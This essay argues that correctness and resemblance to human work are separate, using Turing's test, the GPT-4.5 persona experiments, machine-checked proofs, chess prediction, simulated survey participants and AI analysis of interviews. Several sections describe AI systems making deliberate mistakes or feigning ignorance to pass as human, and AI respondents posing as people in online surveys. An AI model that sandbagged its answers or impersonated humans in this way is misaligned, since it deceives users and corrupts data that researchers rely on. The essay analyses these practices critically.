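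The October 2026 set shows how far AI proofs have improved. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that referees judged GPT-6 Astra's proofs correct for seven of the ten problems, and those of the best system, ProofCouncil, for nine. The problems and the marking had changed since June, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Under the new rules, a wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank answer scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this penalizes a system for the burden of reading its wrong proofs. Another system, Siege, left five problems blank and got three of the other five right.

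## A system that is always right and always recognisable

Suppose AI systems improved until one of them could calculate people's tax bills without making any mistakes. A separate office recalculates every bill from the original receipts and has never found an error. This check is independent because it doesn't depend on how human a bill looks. The program prints every bill as a numbered list, with the relevant paragraph of tax law after each line. No accountant would have the patience to do this, so anyone who sees one of these bills knows at once that a program produced it.

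A system can fail a discrimination test completely without any defect in its work. Judges would identify this program every time, which is the worst possible score, but its tax bills are always correct, and the references to the law make them easier to check.

If the developers wanted the program to pass, they could start by removing the numbering and the references. Taxpayers would lose something useful, but every bill would still be right. The more serious problem is that judges could still recognise the program by its lack of mistakes.

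### How correctness gives a machine away

Suppose accountants get 10% of bills wrong, each independently of the others, and the program's bills now look exactly like theirs. A judge can infer very little from one correct bill, since accountants get nine in ten right. Thirty correct bills in a row are much stronger evidence that the program wrote them, because an accountant would get all 30 right with probability 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%.

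A judge who can recognise wrong bills could therefore attribute every flawless set to the program. The judge would be right about all of the program's sets and about 96% of the accountants' sets, for an average accuracy of 98%. The same strategy would be right 83% of the time with sets of ten and only 55% of the time with single bills.

These figures depend on how often people make mistakes. If accountants got only 1% of bills wrong, about 74% of their sets of 30 would be flawless, and the judge would need sets of about 320 to reach 98% accuracy. The figures also depend on mistakes being independent. Suppose half the accountants are careful and get 1% of bills wrong, while the other half get 19% wrong. The average is still 10%, but about 37% of the accountants' sets would be flawless, nearly all from the careful half, and the judge's accuracy would fall to about 81%.

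If the developers then make the program get 10% of its bills wrong, with the same misread receipts and forgotten allowances as the accountants, judges can no longer tell the two apart. The program passes, but on average three in every 30 taxpayers now get a wrong bill.

The table shows the results for other error rates. In each case, accountants have a 10% chance of getting any given bill wrong, independently of the others, and the judge sees 30 bills from one source and identifies the source as accurately as the number of mistakes allows.

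| Program's error rate | Wrong bills in 30, on average | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 98% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 70% |
| 10% | 3 | 50% |
| 20% | 6 | 78% |
| 40% | 12 | 98% |

The further the program's error rate is from the accountants', whether higher or lower, the more easily the judge can identify it. A program that gets one bill in five wrong comes closer to passing than a flawless one, but a program that gets two in five wrong is about as easy to identify as the flawless one.

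Judges can count a machine's lack of errors against it only if they can notice errors. Those who can't recognise a wrong bill would therefore pass the flawless program once it dropped its odd format.

### Turing's arithmetic

Turing discussed this problem in 1950, while answering people who said that machines cannot make mistakes. He first retorted, "Are they any the worse for that?" He then gave the objection a more sympathetic reading, in which an interrogator sets both players some arithmetic and identifies the machine by its "deadly accuracy". Turing answered that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes to confuse the interrogator.

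Turing's paper may contain an example. In a specimen conversation, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621. The right answer is 105,721, and forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column to the hundreds would produce exactly this error. Turing did not comment on the error, so it could be his own slip. If he intended it, the player is hiding its speed as well as its accuracy.

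The kind of mistake matters too. Turing thought that a mechanical fault would probably reveal the machine by making it choose an unsuitable mistake. An answer of 12 would be unsuitable, because people don't get this sum wrong in that way. To pass as human, the machine needs information about which errors people make and how often. That information would be valuable in a program that helps teachers find out what their pupils have misunderstood, but it is no use to someone who just wants the answer to the sum.

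Turing gave another example in which neither player is human. A differential analyser was a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities and gave approximate answers. Turing suggested that a digital computer could imitate one by giving the value of π as 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 or 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. The computer can work out π to far more places, but to be indistinguishable from the analyser it has to get the second decimal place wrong 45% of the time.

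None of this was a mistake by Turing. He wanted evidence about whether machines can think, and a machine that fakes a forgotten carry can still add. Errors that a machine makes only during a game harm no one, but they start to matter when developers use the game to measure a product and then sell the version that scored best.

### Seagulls and aircraft

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, imagined an island where the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight, fail, and agree on a test instead. They watch a real seagull on one radar screen and a supposed flying machine on another, and certify the machine only if they can never tell which is which. Bullets and soap bubbles fail this test, as they should, but so would helicopters, jets, bats, hummingbirds and perhaps seagulls from any other island.

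The philosophers only wanted a condition that guarantees flight, and they admit that failing their test proves nothing. Turing's defenders can answer the tax program objection in the same way, by saying that his test was never meant to recognise every good system. French agreed that any machine that passed Turing's test would be intelligent, but he objected that the test can detect only the human kind of intelligence.

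That defence is a reply to anyone who treats a failure as evidence of bad work, but it doesn't help developers tell whether their latest version is better than the last. If the old version gets 5% of tax bills wrong and the new one none, the new one does much worse on the test, and knowing that a failure proves nothing doesn't show developers that it has improved.

French also described questions that would identify a machine even if it made no errors. An interrogator might first ask a group of people to rate grand pianos as wheelbarrows, or pens as weapons, on a scale from 0 to 10. The interrogator then asks both players the same questions and picks as the human whichever player comes closer to the group's average answers. No rating is incorrect, but people share many associations from living similar lives, and French thought that a machine would need to have lived such a life to match them.

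French later went further in *Peeking behind the screen*, arguing that only a physical, social and behavioural carbon copy of a person could pass even the ordinary test. GPT-4.5 is not such a copy, yet it has passed a five-minute version. Language models seem to have learned many human associations from text alone. French's method might still expose them, since the interrogators in the five-minute test did not have a list of ratings collected from other people beforehand.

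In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford applied the comparison with flight to engineering. For centuries, people who wanted to fly tried to copy birds, with feathers, flapping wings and sometimes a beak. Hayes and Ford point out that this was sensible, because nobody knew which features of a bird mattered. Engineers made rapid progress once they set separate goals, such as lift, control and power-to-weight ratio, and pursued them by any means that worked. The resulting aircraft can fly at three times the speed of sound but can't land on a branch, and none would pass for a bird.

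In their view, hiding a computer's inhuman talents is like "gluing a beak and feathers onto an airplane". They had seen one Loebner Prize winner do this by sometimes typing a wrong letter on purpose and then going back to correct it at human speed. Good work can count against a person too. At the same contest, some judges took a woman for a machine because her paragraphs were long, well written and full of information.

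The comparison with aircraft is convincing because people can say what an aircraft is for without mentioning birds. Passengers want to arrive safely, and an airline can count how often they do. Similarly, someone can check a tax bill, a sum or a proof against a standard without knowing how people usually do the work.

### What a persona changed

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), a persona prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score in live Turing tests. The prompt set the model's slang and punctuation, and told it that it did not have an expansive knowledge of the world. Because the same model took part with and without the persona, the prompt changed only how much of its ability the model showed and in what style.

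The instructions without the persona had also told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, but this was not enough. LLaMa-3.1-405B also improved with the persona, from 38% to 56%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explained that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by displaying knowledge.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the journal article on these experiments, reports that interrogators' verdicts were among the most accurate when they picked a player as the human because that player didn't know something. One interrogator explained that the player hadn't known something any AI should know. These interrogators were using a milder version of the strategy for flawless sets of tax bills.

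The ranking of the systems is also strange. Without a persona, GPT-4o convinced interrogators that it was human 21% of the time, while the far simpler ELIZA convinced them 23% of the time. The difference is too small to show that ELIZA did better, but nobody choosing a system to answer questions would consider the two equal. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic, or because they did not think an AI would be so rude.

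This experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from feigned ignorance, because the persona also changed the model's apparent age, tone, slang and punctuation. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the games, so most conversations gave a model little opportunity to arouse suspicion by being right. A better experiment would give two versions of a model the same persona and have only one of them make mistakes.

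Jones and Bergen argue that surface style alone could not make a machine seem more human than a real person about half the time, as their test requires. They may well be right, but their argument is about how closely the models resemble people. The experiment did not measure how many of the models' answers were correct.

Experimenters also remove harmless differences. In the Finnish test, Segersven and Henttonen told ChatGPT to make each answer about as long as the human's, since a difference in length might have revealed which answer was ChatGPT's. One of their judges chose between two answers by style, citing a missing comma as one reason.

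### Proofs that no person would write

The real cases closest to the flawless tax program are in mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a proof. Some of them don't involve language models. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to prove that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups so that neither contains a complete Pythagorean triple, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which *a*² + *b*² = *c*².

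That proof takes up about 200 terabytes, and reading it at an ordinary speed without sleeping would take about 250,000 years. A separate program checked it. The proof would immediately fail a discrimination test against proofs written by any group of mathematicians, but its length is no reason to doubt the result.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a more recent example, in which the company's language model, Claude, wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the computer-checked language Lean. The theorem states that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, but it relies on a great deal of difficult theory that Claude also had to formalise.

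Claude took about eleven days to finish the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no unproved placeholders. A placeholder lets an author skip a step and return to it later, so leaving one in a step the theorem depends on would leave the theorem unproved. Few people will read the whole proof. Anthropic's chart of the theorems Claude proved along the way has a scale that runs to 35,000. Nobody could mistake that pace for a person's, but a judge who saw only one short lemma might not be able to tell who wrote it.

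*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reports a machine's discovery that, unlike the previous two examples, settled a question at the centre of a field. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to 0, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points of a network with *n* points, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. After decades of work, theorists had improved on these methods only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of *n*. Many results in the field rested on the hypothesis that no larger improvement was possible.

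Claude discovered an algorithm that refutes both hypotheses. It reduces the number of steps to about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> for 3SUM and *n*<sup>2.9995</sup> for APSP. For a million numbers, the 3SUM improvement saves roughly 1% of the work before overheads, so there is no practical gain for now. But the hypotheses ruled out any gain that grows as a power of *n*, even one this small.

The algorithm multiplies two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), one with *N* rows and *D* columns and the other with *D* rows and *N* columns, where *D* is much smaller than *N*. Their product has *N*² entries, but the application needs at most *N*²/√*D* of them, scattered through the product. Computing these one at a time takes about *N*²√*D* steps, and writing out the whole product takes at least *N*². The new algorithm modifies Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for computing the whole product by leaving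 out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. If *D* is small enough, this takes about *N*²/*D*<sup>0.063</sup> steps, fewer than the number of entries in the full product.

Theorists had already shown how to translate 3SUM and APSP into a matrix problem of this kind. They did so to argue that the matrix problem must be hard, because the translations turn any fast algorithm for it into fast algorithms for 3SUM and APSP.

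Alman and Vassilevska Williams, specialists in the field, worked through the algorithm and take full responsibility for the paper, and Claude verified the main results in Lean. Readers had good reason to want both checks, because many experts had come to regard the matrix problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field. Someone who judged the result by how plausible it looked to those experts would probably have rejected it.

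The published paper is quite readable for a specialist, partly because its human authors set out to understand, simplify and strengthen what Claude had found, and to make the presentation accessible. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed in the same month. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers could tell that a machine discovered the algorithm. They might well fail, since people wrote up the result, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success.

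A machine proof can be valid whether or not it resembles human work. The 200-terabyte proof looks nothing like a human proof, while the 3SUM paper reads much like other papers in its field. The reason to believe either result is that a person or program checked it.

### Work that nobody understands

Mathematicians usually want a proof to show them why a theorem is true, not just that it is, so that they can use the idea elsewhere. A critic could therefore say that the always-right system is much less valuable than it sounds if its work is too alien for anyone to follow.

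The 3SUM result gives this objection some support. Alman and Vassilevska Williams wanted to extend the result from whole numbers to real numbers. An earlier translation for real numbers led to a slightly different matrix problem from the one the new algorithm solves, so they had to trace the old argument to the exact step that used a matrix algorithm and change that step. They could not have found it with only a certificate that the first theorem was correct. They also obtained faster algorithms for several other problems, including one used to compare the structures of RNA molecules.

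By contrast, the proof about 7,825 leaves no doubt about the answer, but it gives a reader little idea of why the limit is 7,825 and not, say, 9,000. A mathematician who cares about the reason could reasonably be disappointed.

This is a good argument for valuing intelligibility but a poor one for valuing resemblance to human work, because work often has one quality without the other. Plenty of human work is hard to understand. The numbered lines and legal references in the tax program's bills made them easier to understand, but also revealed that a machine had written them. Human mathematicians often leave out steps they find obvious, so a proof that included those steps would be less typical of human work but easier for a student to follow.

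How much intelligibility matters also depends on what people want the work for. A taxpayer can pay the right amount without an explanation but needs one to dispute the bill. If a customer asked for an explanation, a correct number alone doesn't meet the standard for that job. The customer can judge the explanation directly by trying to follow it.

### When a recognisable feature is a warning

Readers sometimes learn to distrust the features they recognise machine work by, and they can be right to. An invented reference, for instance, is both a typical sign of a language model and a fault in the paper. The always-right system therefore seems to be an unfair example, since its recognisable features are harmless only because we assume they are.

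A feature that identifies a bill's source is a warning only if that source is unreliable. Suppose half the bills in a pile come from the flawless program and half from accountants who get 10% wrong. If nobody can tell them apart, each bill has a 95% chance of being right, and an inspector who wants to find every mistake has to check the whole pile. If the program's bills are recognisable, the inspector only has to check the accountants' half.

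Now suppose the program gets 30% of its bills wrong. In this case its recognisable features are a warning, and the inspector should start with the program's half. However reliable the program is, these features help the inspector decide what to check, and the developers would take that information away if they made the program indistinguishable from an accountant. This assumes that the inspector knows each source's record and does not mark work down merely because a machine produced it.

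Disguising a recognisable feature does the most harm when the feature is itself a fault. A developer who learns that readers spot invented references could make the model look up every reference before citing it, which would improve the papers, or train it to invent more plausible ones. Either change would help the model in a discrimination test, but the second would leave readers worse off, because the invented references would still be there and would be harder to spot.

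Flawless-looking results can also be a bad sign. If a laboratory reports that it weighed a sample 30 times and got the same figure to the last digit each time, a reader may suspect that nobody weighed anything, since a sensitive balance usually gives slightly different readings. The thought experiment still holds, because made-up readings are invalid however tidy they look, and a system that always reported real measurements truthfully would report the scatter too.

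### How anyone knows that the work is right

The thought experiment assumes an independent check that never fails, but real checks can fail. A sceptic could object that people can never know that a system is always right, only that it has passed the checks they have made so far.

The objection is correct that a sample of bills cannot show that the program makes no mistakes. Thirty flawless bills are enough to identify the program with 98% accuracy when accountants get 10% wrong, but a program that got 9.5% wrong would still produce 30 correct bills in a row about one time in 20. By the same reasoning, 300 correct bills rule out an error rate above about 1% and 3,000 rule out a rate above about 0.1%, but no number of correct bills can establish that the rate is zero.

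A proof checker examines each proof rather than estimating how often its author goes wrong. Claude could have failed at Fermat's Last Theorem a thousand times, and the final Lean proof would be no less secure. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but that takes much less work than reading the proof.

None of this makes the discrimination test a better guide. The judge who recognised the program by its accuracy had to know which bills were wrong, and so relied on the same kind of check. If that check is unreliable, so are the judge's verdicts. A sceptic who distrusts every available check cannot know whether the accountants' bills are right either, so finding that the program's bills look just like theirs would give the sceptic little reason to trust the program.

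People can also make a check easier to trust. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Their proof relied on a computer to work through well over a thousand cases, and many mathematicians were uneasy because they couldn't check that part by hand. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a general-purpose proof checker verified the whole argument, including the computer's part. The new version was no more like something a person would write, but doubters had to trust far less code.

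## Work for which people are the yardstick

Some tasks, unlike working out a tax bill, aim to reproduce what people do, so people's behavior is the only standard for judging the result. If a program forecasts how voters will answer a question and they answer differently, the forecast is wrong, however sensible the program's answer was. For these tasks, resemblance to people is part of validity, and a program can even fail by answering more accurately than people would.

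### Two scores for a chess program

Chess players usually score a program by how often it wins. On the Elo scale, a side rated 100 points higher should take about 64% of the available game points. Researchers can also score a program by how well it predicts people, taking positions from real games and counting how often the program picks the move the player made.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, found that a program can play chess very well but match human moves poorly. They tested 15 versions of Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, each with a different limit on how far ahead it could look. Chess websites use such limits to give ordinary players a chance. The versions matched only 33% to 41% of human moves, and weakening the program did not make its play more human. The strongest version was the best predictor of even fairly weak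 players' moves, though it would have beaten them easily.

The chess program Maia learned from human games to predict a player's next move, not to win. Each of its nine versions learned from 12 million games between players of similar strength. Each version correctly predicted 51% to 53% of the moves of the players it predicted best, who were usually close in strength to those it had learned from. Looking ahead, which strong chess programs depend on, lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

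In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) raised the record to 57.1% with Maia-3, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia on the same positions. They also trained a network of the same general design on a strong program's games against itself. That network added more than 100 Elo points to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, and versions of Leela with this design beat Stockfish in several tournaments. A better design helped with both goals, but the researchers still had to choose which games to train on.

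No program can predict every move, because players of equal strength choose different moves in the same position, so a score of 57% is better than it may sound. Suppose 60% of players recapture a piece and 40% push a pawn. A program that always predicts "recapture" is right 60% of the time, which is the best possible score, but anyone who saw enough games in which it always recaptured would notice that it doesn't play like these players. A program that recaptures at random 60% of the time and otherwise pushes the pawn matches how they play, but it predicts a given player's move correctly only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). So even when people are the yardstick, the program that best predicts their moves may not be the one that best imitates them.

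*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the version of Maia that learned from players rated around 1100 reached a rating of 1487 on Lichess, the website that supplied the games. Weak players make many different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often a decent one. Maia plays the most common move, which may explain why it earned a higher rating than the players it learned from.

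Someone who wants to know whether a sacrifice works should use Stockfish. Maia is better for a coach who wants to know which mistake a pupil is likely to make, or for someone who wants a realistic practice opponent. The coach probably needs both programs, since predicting a move doesn't establish whether it is a mistake. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a network to predict blunders, and used Stockfish's evaluations to decide which human moves counted as blunders.

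Neither score needs a judge. Researchers compare Maia's predictions with recorded moves, so it doesn't matter whether anyone thinks a move looks human.

### Simulated survey participants

Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model to answer in place of people. They describe a person to the model, such as a 52-year-old Methodist from Ohio who owns a hardware shop, and record the model's answers for that person. A sample of these answers is valid for a particular purpose if it leads to the same conclusions as real people's answers would.

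Argyle and colleagues proposed this method in *Out of One, Many* (2022), using GPT-3 and descriptions of real participants in American surveys. They argued that a model should meet at least four criteria:

- **Social science Turing test:** readers can't distinguish the model's answers from comparable human ones.
- **Backward continuity:** readers can infer from the answers what sort of person the model was meant to be.
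- **Forward continuity:** the answers follow naturally from the description that the model received.
- **Pattern correspondence:** ideas, backgrounds and behaviour go together in the answers as they do in human data.

Failing any one of these lowers confidence in the model. Only the Turing test concerns indistinguishability, and a sample can pass it and still be useless. If a model wrote a thousand convincing answers that all sounded like the same kind of young city-dweller, a reader might not doubt any one of them, but the sample would badly misrepresent the country.

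Researchers can still test the other criteria when they can't run a Turing test. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) had no human conversations to compare with the model's, but tested forward continuity and pattern correspondence. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) proposed "Turing Experiments", which test whether a model can reproduce the behaviour of participants in a particular study, rather than whether it can pass for one person.

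Some early results were encouraging. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports that GPT-3's answers correlated with human answers at 0.90 to 0.94 in the work by Argyle and colleagues. But a model can reproduce broad tendencies and still get much else wrong.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work. They gave each model descriptions of real employees and asked it to fill in the questionnaire. The table compares the results on several measures.

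| Measure | Real employees | Simulated employees |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between managers and others, in human standard deviations | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Difference by education, in human standard deviations | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Spread of one person's answers (standard deviation) | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Success at predicting other real employees' scores (*R*²) | 0.28 | −0.14 |

The models did well on the difference between managers and other staff, and fairly well on education, but their answers were too close to the middle of the scale. The last row comes from training a statistical model on each set of answers and testing it on real employees it had not seen. A negative *R*² means its predictions were worse than predicting the average score for everyone.

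The models' answers also contained relationships that the human answers did not. Psychologists use surveys like this to test whether one thing affects another through a third, such as whether a good attitude to change improves people's work by making them more engaged. Of seven such paths that showed no significant effect in the human data, four showed one in the models' answers. A sample of 263 people can miss small effects, so some of the four might exist, but the simulated answers are poor evidence for them.

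Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined several such measures into an overall score for similarity to the human data. The best language model scored 0.81. A statistical formula that copied the spread of other employees' answers and the correlations between them scored 0.82. The real answers of the people the models were imitating scored 0.89. A simple classifier could also separate every model's sample from the human one, typically with near-perfect accuracy. The samples were therefore easy to tell apart by comparing whole questionnaires, even if each answer looked reasonable.

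Simulated answers that vary too little can do harm even when their average is right. Suppose half of a company's staff rate a new policy 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5. If every simulated employee rates it 3, the average is correct and no single answer is strange, but the managers will not learn that the policy has split the company. Researchers may also use simulated answers to decide how many people to recruit for an experiment. If the simulated standard deviation is half the real one, they will recruit only about a quarter of the people they need.

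A model can also fail at this kind of work by giving more accurate answers than people would, a problem that *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) discusses under the name "hyper-accuracy distortion". If 500 simulated members of the public all say that an adult has 206 bones, their answers are correct, but the sample misrepresents what the public knows.

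Models do even worse at standing in for particular individuals. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 19 studies in which researchers built "digital twins" of people from detailed information about them. The correlation between a twin's answers and its person's averaged about 0.2, so the twins accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people.

*Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with the World Values Survey, and even tiny human samples did surprisingly well. One person's answer was closer to the population's than the synthetic data was in 47.5% of cases, and two people's answers were closer in 60.8%. With 16 people, the human sample was significantly more reliable. Surveying 16 people costs so little that a researcher would need a good reason not to do it.

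Adding more simulated people makes an estimate more precise but doesn't correct an error they all share. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* compared answers from 193 people and five open models about stereotypes of 50 groups. The models rated historically marginalised groups more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively.

Opinions also change after a model's training ends. Beltoft and Galke (2025), in *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted*, imagine asking a model trained on data up to 2020 what Danes think of the United States. It might reply that Danes generally have a favourable view, and a reader couldn't tell from the wording that the answer was out of date. Newer models that can search the web may find recent polls, but they would then be relying on surveys that people had already done.

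Simulated participants can still help a researcher catch a confusing question before a survey goes out, even if their answers don't vary the way real people's do. Reporting what the public thinks requires evidence from the public, but a simulated sample can provide a first guess, which is more useful the more closely the sample has matched real answers to similar questions.

### AI respondents in a real survey

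Researchers who simulate participants know that they are doing it. But in 2025, Sean Westwood warned that AI respondents can also pass as people in online surveys meant only for people. Successful imitation makes these responses invalid, because researchers mistake them for people's answers.

Suppose 1,000 people answer a poll and candidate A leads by 510 to 490. If someone slips in 40 AI respondents that all choose B, B leads by 530 to 510. The pollster can't remove them by looking for odd answers, because their answers seem normal.

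A survey that AI systems have partly answered is invalid even if nobody intends to change its result. If half of 1,000 respondents are AI systems that exactly reproduce the pattern in the other half's answers, the percentages stay the same, but the pollster reports a margin of error of about 3 points when the margin for 500 people is about 4.4. A survey result is a claim that a certain number of people gave certain answers, so its validity depends on who answered. The pollster can't establish that from how human the answers look and needs another check, such as recruiting people in person.

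### The dispute over interpreting interviews

Many social scientists analyse interviews by attaching short labels, or codes, to passages and then grouping the codes into themes. Careful researchers can find different themes in the same interviews, so a machine's analysis can't be marked against a single correct answer. The natural alternative is to compare it with a human analysis.

In an open letter signed by more than 400 scholars, Tanisha Jowsey, Virginia Braun, Victoria Clarke and two colleagues argued that qualitative research should remain "a distinctly human practice". According to De Paoli's *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), their main reason is that generative AI can't make meaning, because it predicts text without understanding the world the text is about. The letter focuses on reflexive analysis, in which researchers examine how their own background and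 assumptions shape what they find. Jowsey and colleagues reject AI at every stage of such work, including the first round of coding.

Jowsey also led a team that tested Microsoft's chatbot Copilot on five collections of interviews that other researchers had already analysed. One collection covered 12 parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and 21 practitioners who worked with such parents. Copilot produced eight themes, all about the parents, and left out the practitioners. Of its eight quotations, seven were fabricated and one was modified. The published human analysis had 60 quotations, 57 of them word for word and three modified.

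These results are terrible, but De Paoli blames how the team used Copilot. They gave it a whole collection of interviews at once, asked for every stage of the analysis in one complicated prompt, and made little attempt to improve the output. De Paoli compares this to judging musicians by the first sound they make on an unfamiliar instrument.

De Paoli repeated the analysis of the parenting interviews in smaller steps. GPT-4o coded one interview at a time, then compared lists of codes to merge duplicates, and then grouped the codes into themes. This produced 273 codes, each with a quotation. De Paoli checked 21 of these quotations against the interviews and found all of them, although the model had shortened four.

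The two tests used different systems and took place more than a year apart, so the improvement may come partly from the model as well as the method. De Paoli's result still refutes the claim that a language model can't produce an analysis with real quotations.

### What can be checked and what can't

Anyone with the transcripts can check a quotation. De Paoli's sample of 21 contained no fabrications, but with a sample that small, up to about one in eight of the 273 quotations could still be fabricated. Searching the transcripts for all 273 would have settled the matter and would not have taken long.

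The four shortened quotations are a more serious problem than they sound. In one, a practitioner complained that there was never any childcare "or school holidays or whatever", then said that this was basic and that "we need to be able to provide" it. The model joined the two parts into "never any childcare we need to be able to provide", without marking the cut. De Paoli points out that the published human analysis had also altered this quotation. Both versions keep the general meaning, but a reader would want to know that words are missing, and a program could easily restore the full passage.

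Themes are much harder to check. De Paoli compared the labels and some of the descriptions of the model's themes with those of the published ones, and found counterparts for most of them, for both parents and practitioners. The model missed a theme about trauma when it analysed the two groups separately but produced it when it analysed them together. De Paoli calls the comparison preliminary and doesn't think the system did better than the original researchers.

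A match between labels is weak evidence because many of the labels are so general. "Emotional Challenges in Parenting" and "Support Systems and Community" would suit almost any study of parents under strain. A useful negative control would be to give a model the topic of the study, but none of the interviews, and ask it to list likely themes. If that list matched the published themes just as well, the original match would be no evidence that the model had learned anything from what the parents said.

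De Paoli defends the comparison with human work by analogy with Turing, replacing the question of whether machines can perform qualitative analysis with whether an artificial system can produce results close enough to a human analyst's. The published version, *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2026), changes the question slightly and compares researchers who use language models with researchers who don't. De Paoli then answers critics much as Turing did. When they object that a model doesn't understand, De Paoli replies that nobody can inspect another person's understanding either. When they object that models invent quotations, De Paoli replies that people do too, since Jowsey's team found fabricated quotations in some of the published human studies.

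These replies rebut the claim that a machine's analysis must be bad because a machine made it. They don't show that an analysis is good if it is close to a human one. As Beltoft and Galke explain, qualitative research does not aim to find a single objective truth. If two good analyses can differ, a machine's analysis can be good without matching the published one, and one that does match can repeat the published one's mistakes.

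A comparison with several people is more informative than a comparison with one, because it shows how much people differ from one another. In *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Van den Berkmortel, Westra and colleagues had two researchers and two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, apply the same list of codes to a tenth of 317 newspaper articles. They measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two researchers scored 0.703 with each other. GPT-5 scored 0.487 and Gemini 0.507 against the coding the researchers had agreed on.

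The models differed from the people more than the people differed from each other. The researchers had developed the list of codes together, though, which probably made them agree more than two strangers would. The models also applied about 180 codes where the people applied 138. Van den Berkmortel and colleagues suggest that the models may have coded a topic whenever an article mentioned it, while the people coded it only if it mattered to the article. Whether the extra codes are errors depends on the job. They would distort a count of how often newspapers praised nurses, but a researcher who only wanted help finding relevant passages could ignore them.

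There are better ways to test a theme than to check whether another analyst also found it. A researcher can read the passages that are supposed to support it and search the interviews for passages that contradict it. It may also be possible to ask the interviewees whether the theme makes sense to them, or to have experts rate several analyses without knowing who made them. A theme that passes these tests is worth having even if no earlier analyst thought of it.

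The open letter's argument is strongest where reflexivity is part of the definition of the work. A car that covers the route of a marathon hasn't run a marathon. If a reflexive analysis is by definition a researcher's account of their own encounter with the interviews, no machine output can count as one. That standard is legitimate, but it doesn't mean that a machine's list of themes is wrong, or useless to a health service that wants to know what parents are complaining about.

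### Does it matter how a machine produced the work?

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Block imagines a machine that stores a list of sensible conversations. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The list would be impossibly large in practice, but the argument requires only that such a machine be possible in principle. The machine would pass Turing's test, yet all the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'.

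Many psychologists make a similar distinction. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) call two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs. For strong equivalence, their processes must also match on seven features, including trial and revision, willingness to stay uncertain, and response to criticism. Richardson and colleagues propose tests for these features, such as giving a system a problem that has no single answer and seeing whether it notices. They accept that a system with a fuller process could score higher despite reaching a worse answer. That is reasonable for a measure of intelligence, but it would make little sense for choosing a tax program, where the answer matters more than the process.

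In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short psychological tasks to 97 people and to three AI models, which completed the whole set 50 times each. On 13 tasks, the models' overall performance did not differ significantly from people's. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell people from models, using either overall performance or details such as the order of clicks, how often they repeated a choice after winning, and which kinds of mistakes they made.

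On the 13 matched tasks, a classifier scored 0.88 on average when it used the details of each attempt, and 0.55 when it used overall performance. The score is the chance that the classifier, shown one human attempt and one machine attempt, rates the human one as more human, so guessing gives 0.5. In a CAPTCHA, for example, people and models were about equally good at picking the right pictures but clicked on them in different patterns.

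The comparison somewhat favours process, because the researchers summarised performance in one number for each task but usually used several for process, which gives a classifier more information. Three of the four authors also work for Proof of Human, a company with an obvious interest in telling people and machines apart. Still, the gap between 0.88 and 0.55 is large, and systems built so differently would plausibly leave different traces.

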